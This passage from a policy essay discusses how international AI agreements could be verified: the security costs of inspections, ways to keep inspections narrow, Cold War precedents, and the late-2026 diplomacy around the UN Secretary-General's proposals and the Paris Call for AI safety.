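Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this danger. If accepting inspectors reduced each country's security by an amount worth 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from cooperating, each country could spend at most 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5. The shortest workable response time would rise from 6.9 to 8.6 months, and the agreement would end around month 12 instead of month 19. If the lost security were worth 1.5, no agreement would be possible even if monitoring were free.

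Baker et al. and Harack et al. reply that computers can prove compliance without revealing secrets, in a way that Cold War inspectors couldn't. A secure data centre could confirm that a training run was legal without showing anyone the model. This would protect trade secrets well if it worked, but it wouldn't hide the sites' locations, and both governments would first have to trust the equipment.

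A simpler answer is to keep inspections narrow. Harack and colleagues recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting a data centre doesn't expose the site. Baker and colleagues would exempt small computing projects. Exempting military data centres would also reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information, but it would give a government an obvious place to put a forbidden project. Any exemption would therefore need a limit on the number of chips it covered, which inspectors could enforce by checking deliveries without entering the building.

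Declaring its large data centres would add little to the security risk the United States already faces, because satellites photograph them and American companies publish their spending and many of their plans. China has published less about its own, so the same declaration would reveal more. A Chinese government might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

The late Cold War offers some encouragement. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles made new treaties possible, including the 1987 agreement to eliminate a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Coe and Vaynman's argument is best read as a warning about which methods to develop, because inspections that reveal less about the inspected country may help more than cheaper ones.

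### The diplomacy of late 2026

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has made verification part of his case for an AI agreement. In September 2026 he said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

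The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the UN chief suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

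Governments could agree on definitions, a form for declarations and a programme of voluntary visits within a year. If Harack and colleagues are right about the work involved, it would take longer to develop technical methods that could check what a data centre computes. The framework could include some of those methods later, but only if governments paid for the research now.

Participants at the Barbados summit also called for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This proposal would be much easier to verify. Harack and colleagues rate this kind of agreement as verifiable today, since members of a shared centre can see for themselves what it contains. Running such centres would also give inspectors from many countries practice at counting chips and checking how much they are used, without anyone having to open a secret site.

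The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which France published on 9 November, lists verification among the areas where results are urgently needed. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Common tests would make it harder for a company to report only the benchmarks that suit it. But an evaluation framework covers the models that developers choose to submit. Testing those doesn't show how many chips a country has or whether it is training others.

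Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was weak. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI computing power and its two largest groups of AI developers.

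Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to take part in the talks.
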